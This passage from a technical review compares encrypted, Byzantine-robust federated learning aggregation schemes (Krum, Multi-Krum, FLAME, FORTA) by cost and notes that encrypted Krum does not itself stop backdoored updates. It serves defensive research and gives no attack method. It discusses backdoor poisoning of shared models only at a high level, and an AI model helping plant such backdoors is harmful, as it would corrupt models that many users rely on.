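|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | FLAME | 100 | About 20 million | 6.1 hours per round | Two servers that don't collude |
| Jiang and colleagues | Multi-Krum | 50 | 21 million | 3.9 hours per epoch | A key centre |
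| Kasyap and colleagues | Krum | 100 | 100,000 | 13 GB of communication | One honest server |
| Kasyap and colleagues | Limit on length | 100 | 100,000 | 0.005 GB of communication | One honest server |

Krum uses a lot of resources because it compares every pair of clients. Ten clients form 45 pairs and 100 clients form 4,950, and the communication Kasyap and colleagues report rises almost in proportion, from 0.11 GB to 13 GB. They report 26 GB for 200 clients, which looks too low because the number of pairs quadruples. These figures are also for a very small model, with 100,000 weights. If communication grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model the size of the Reddit one would need about 2,600 GB per round with 100 clients.

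Checking a limit on length still takes far less computation because the server examines each client separately. The check has also become faster. Kasyap and colleagues measured 4,742 seconds for *RoFL* on a model with 818,000 weights and about one second for their own system. Their system is faster partly because it makes a different trust assumption from *RoFL*, which works with a single server.

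Other designs try to reduce overhead or make the calculations more reliable. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) compresses updates before the encrypted comparison and reports overhead about ten or more times lower than that of ShieldFL, an earlier system. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), clients hold shares of one another's updates and add up only the shares of selected updates, so under Multi-Krum the server recovers only the sum of those updates. An error-correcting code repairs the result if some clients send false shares. *FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) works directly with real numbers to address the rounding errors and overflows that can arise when such schemes convert model weights to whole numbers. It uses a modified Krum to find outliers.

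Encryption protects the clients' data but doesn't make the aggregation rule any better at stopping backdoors. Kasyap and colleagues' encrypted Krum ranks updates just as ordinary Krum does, so a malicious update that passes one will also pass the other. They tested it with up to 40% malicious clients and found that main-task accuracy barely fell. This doesn't show that it stops backdoors, because a successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged and they don't plot attack success.
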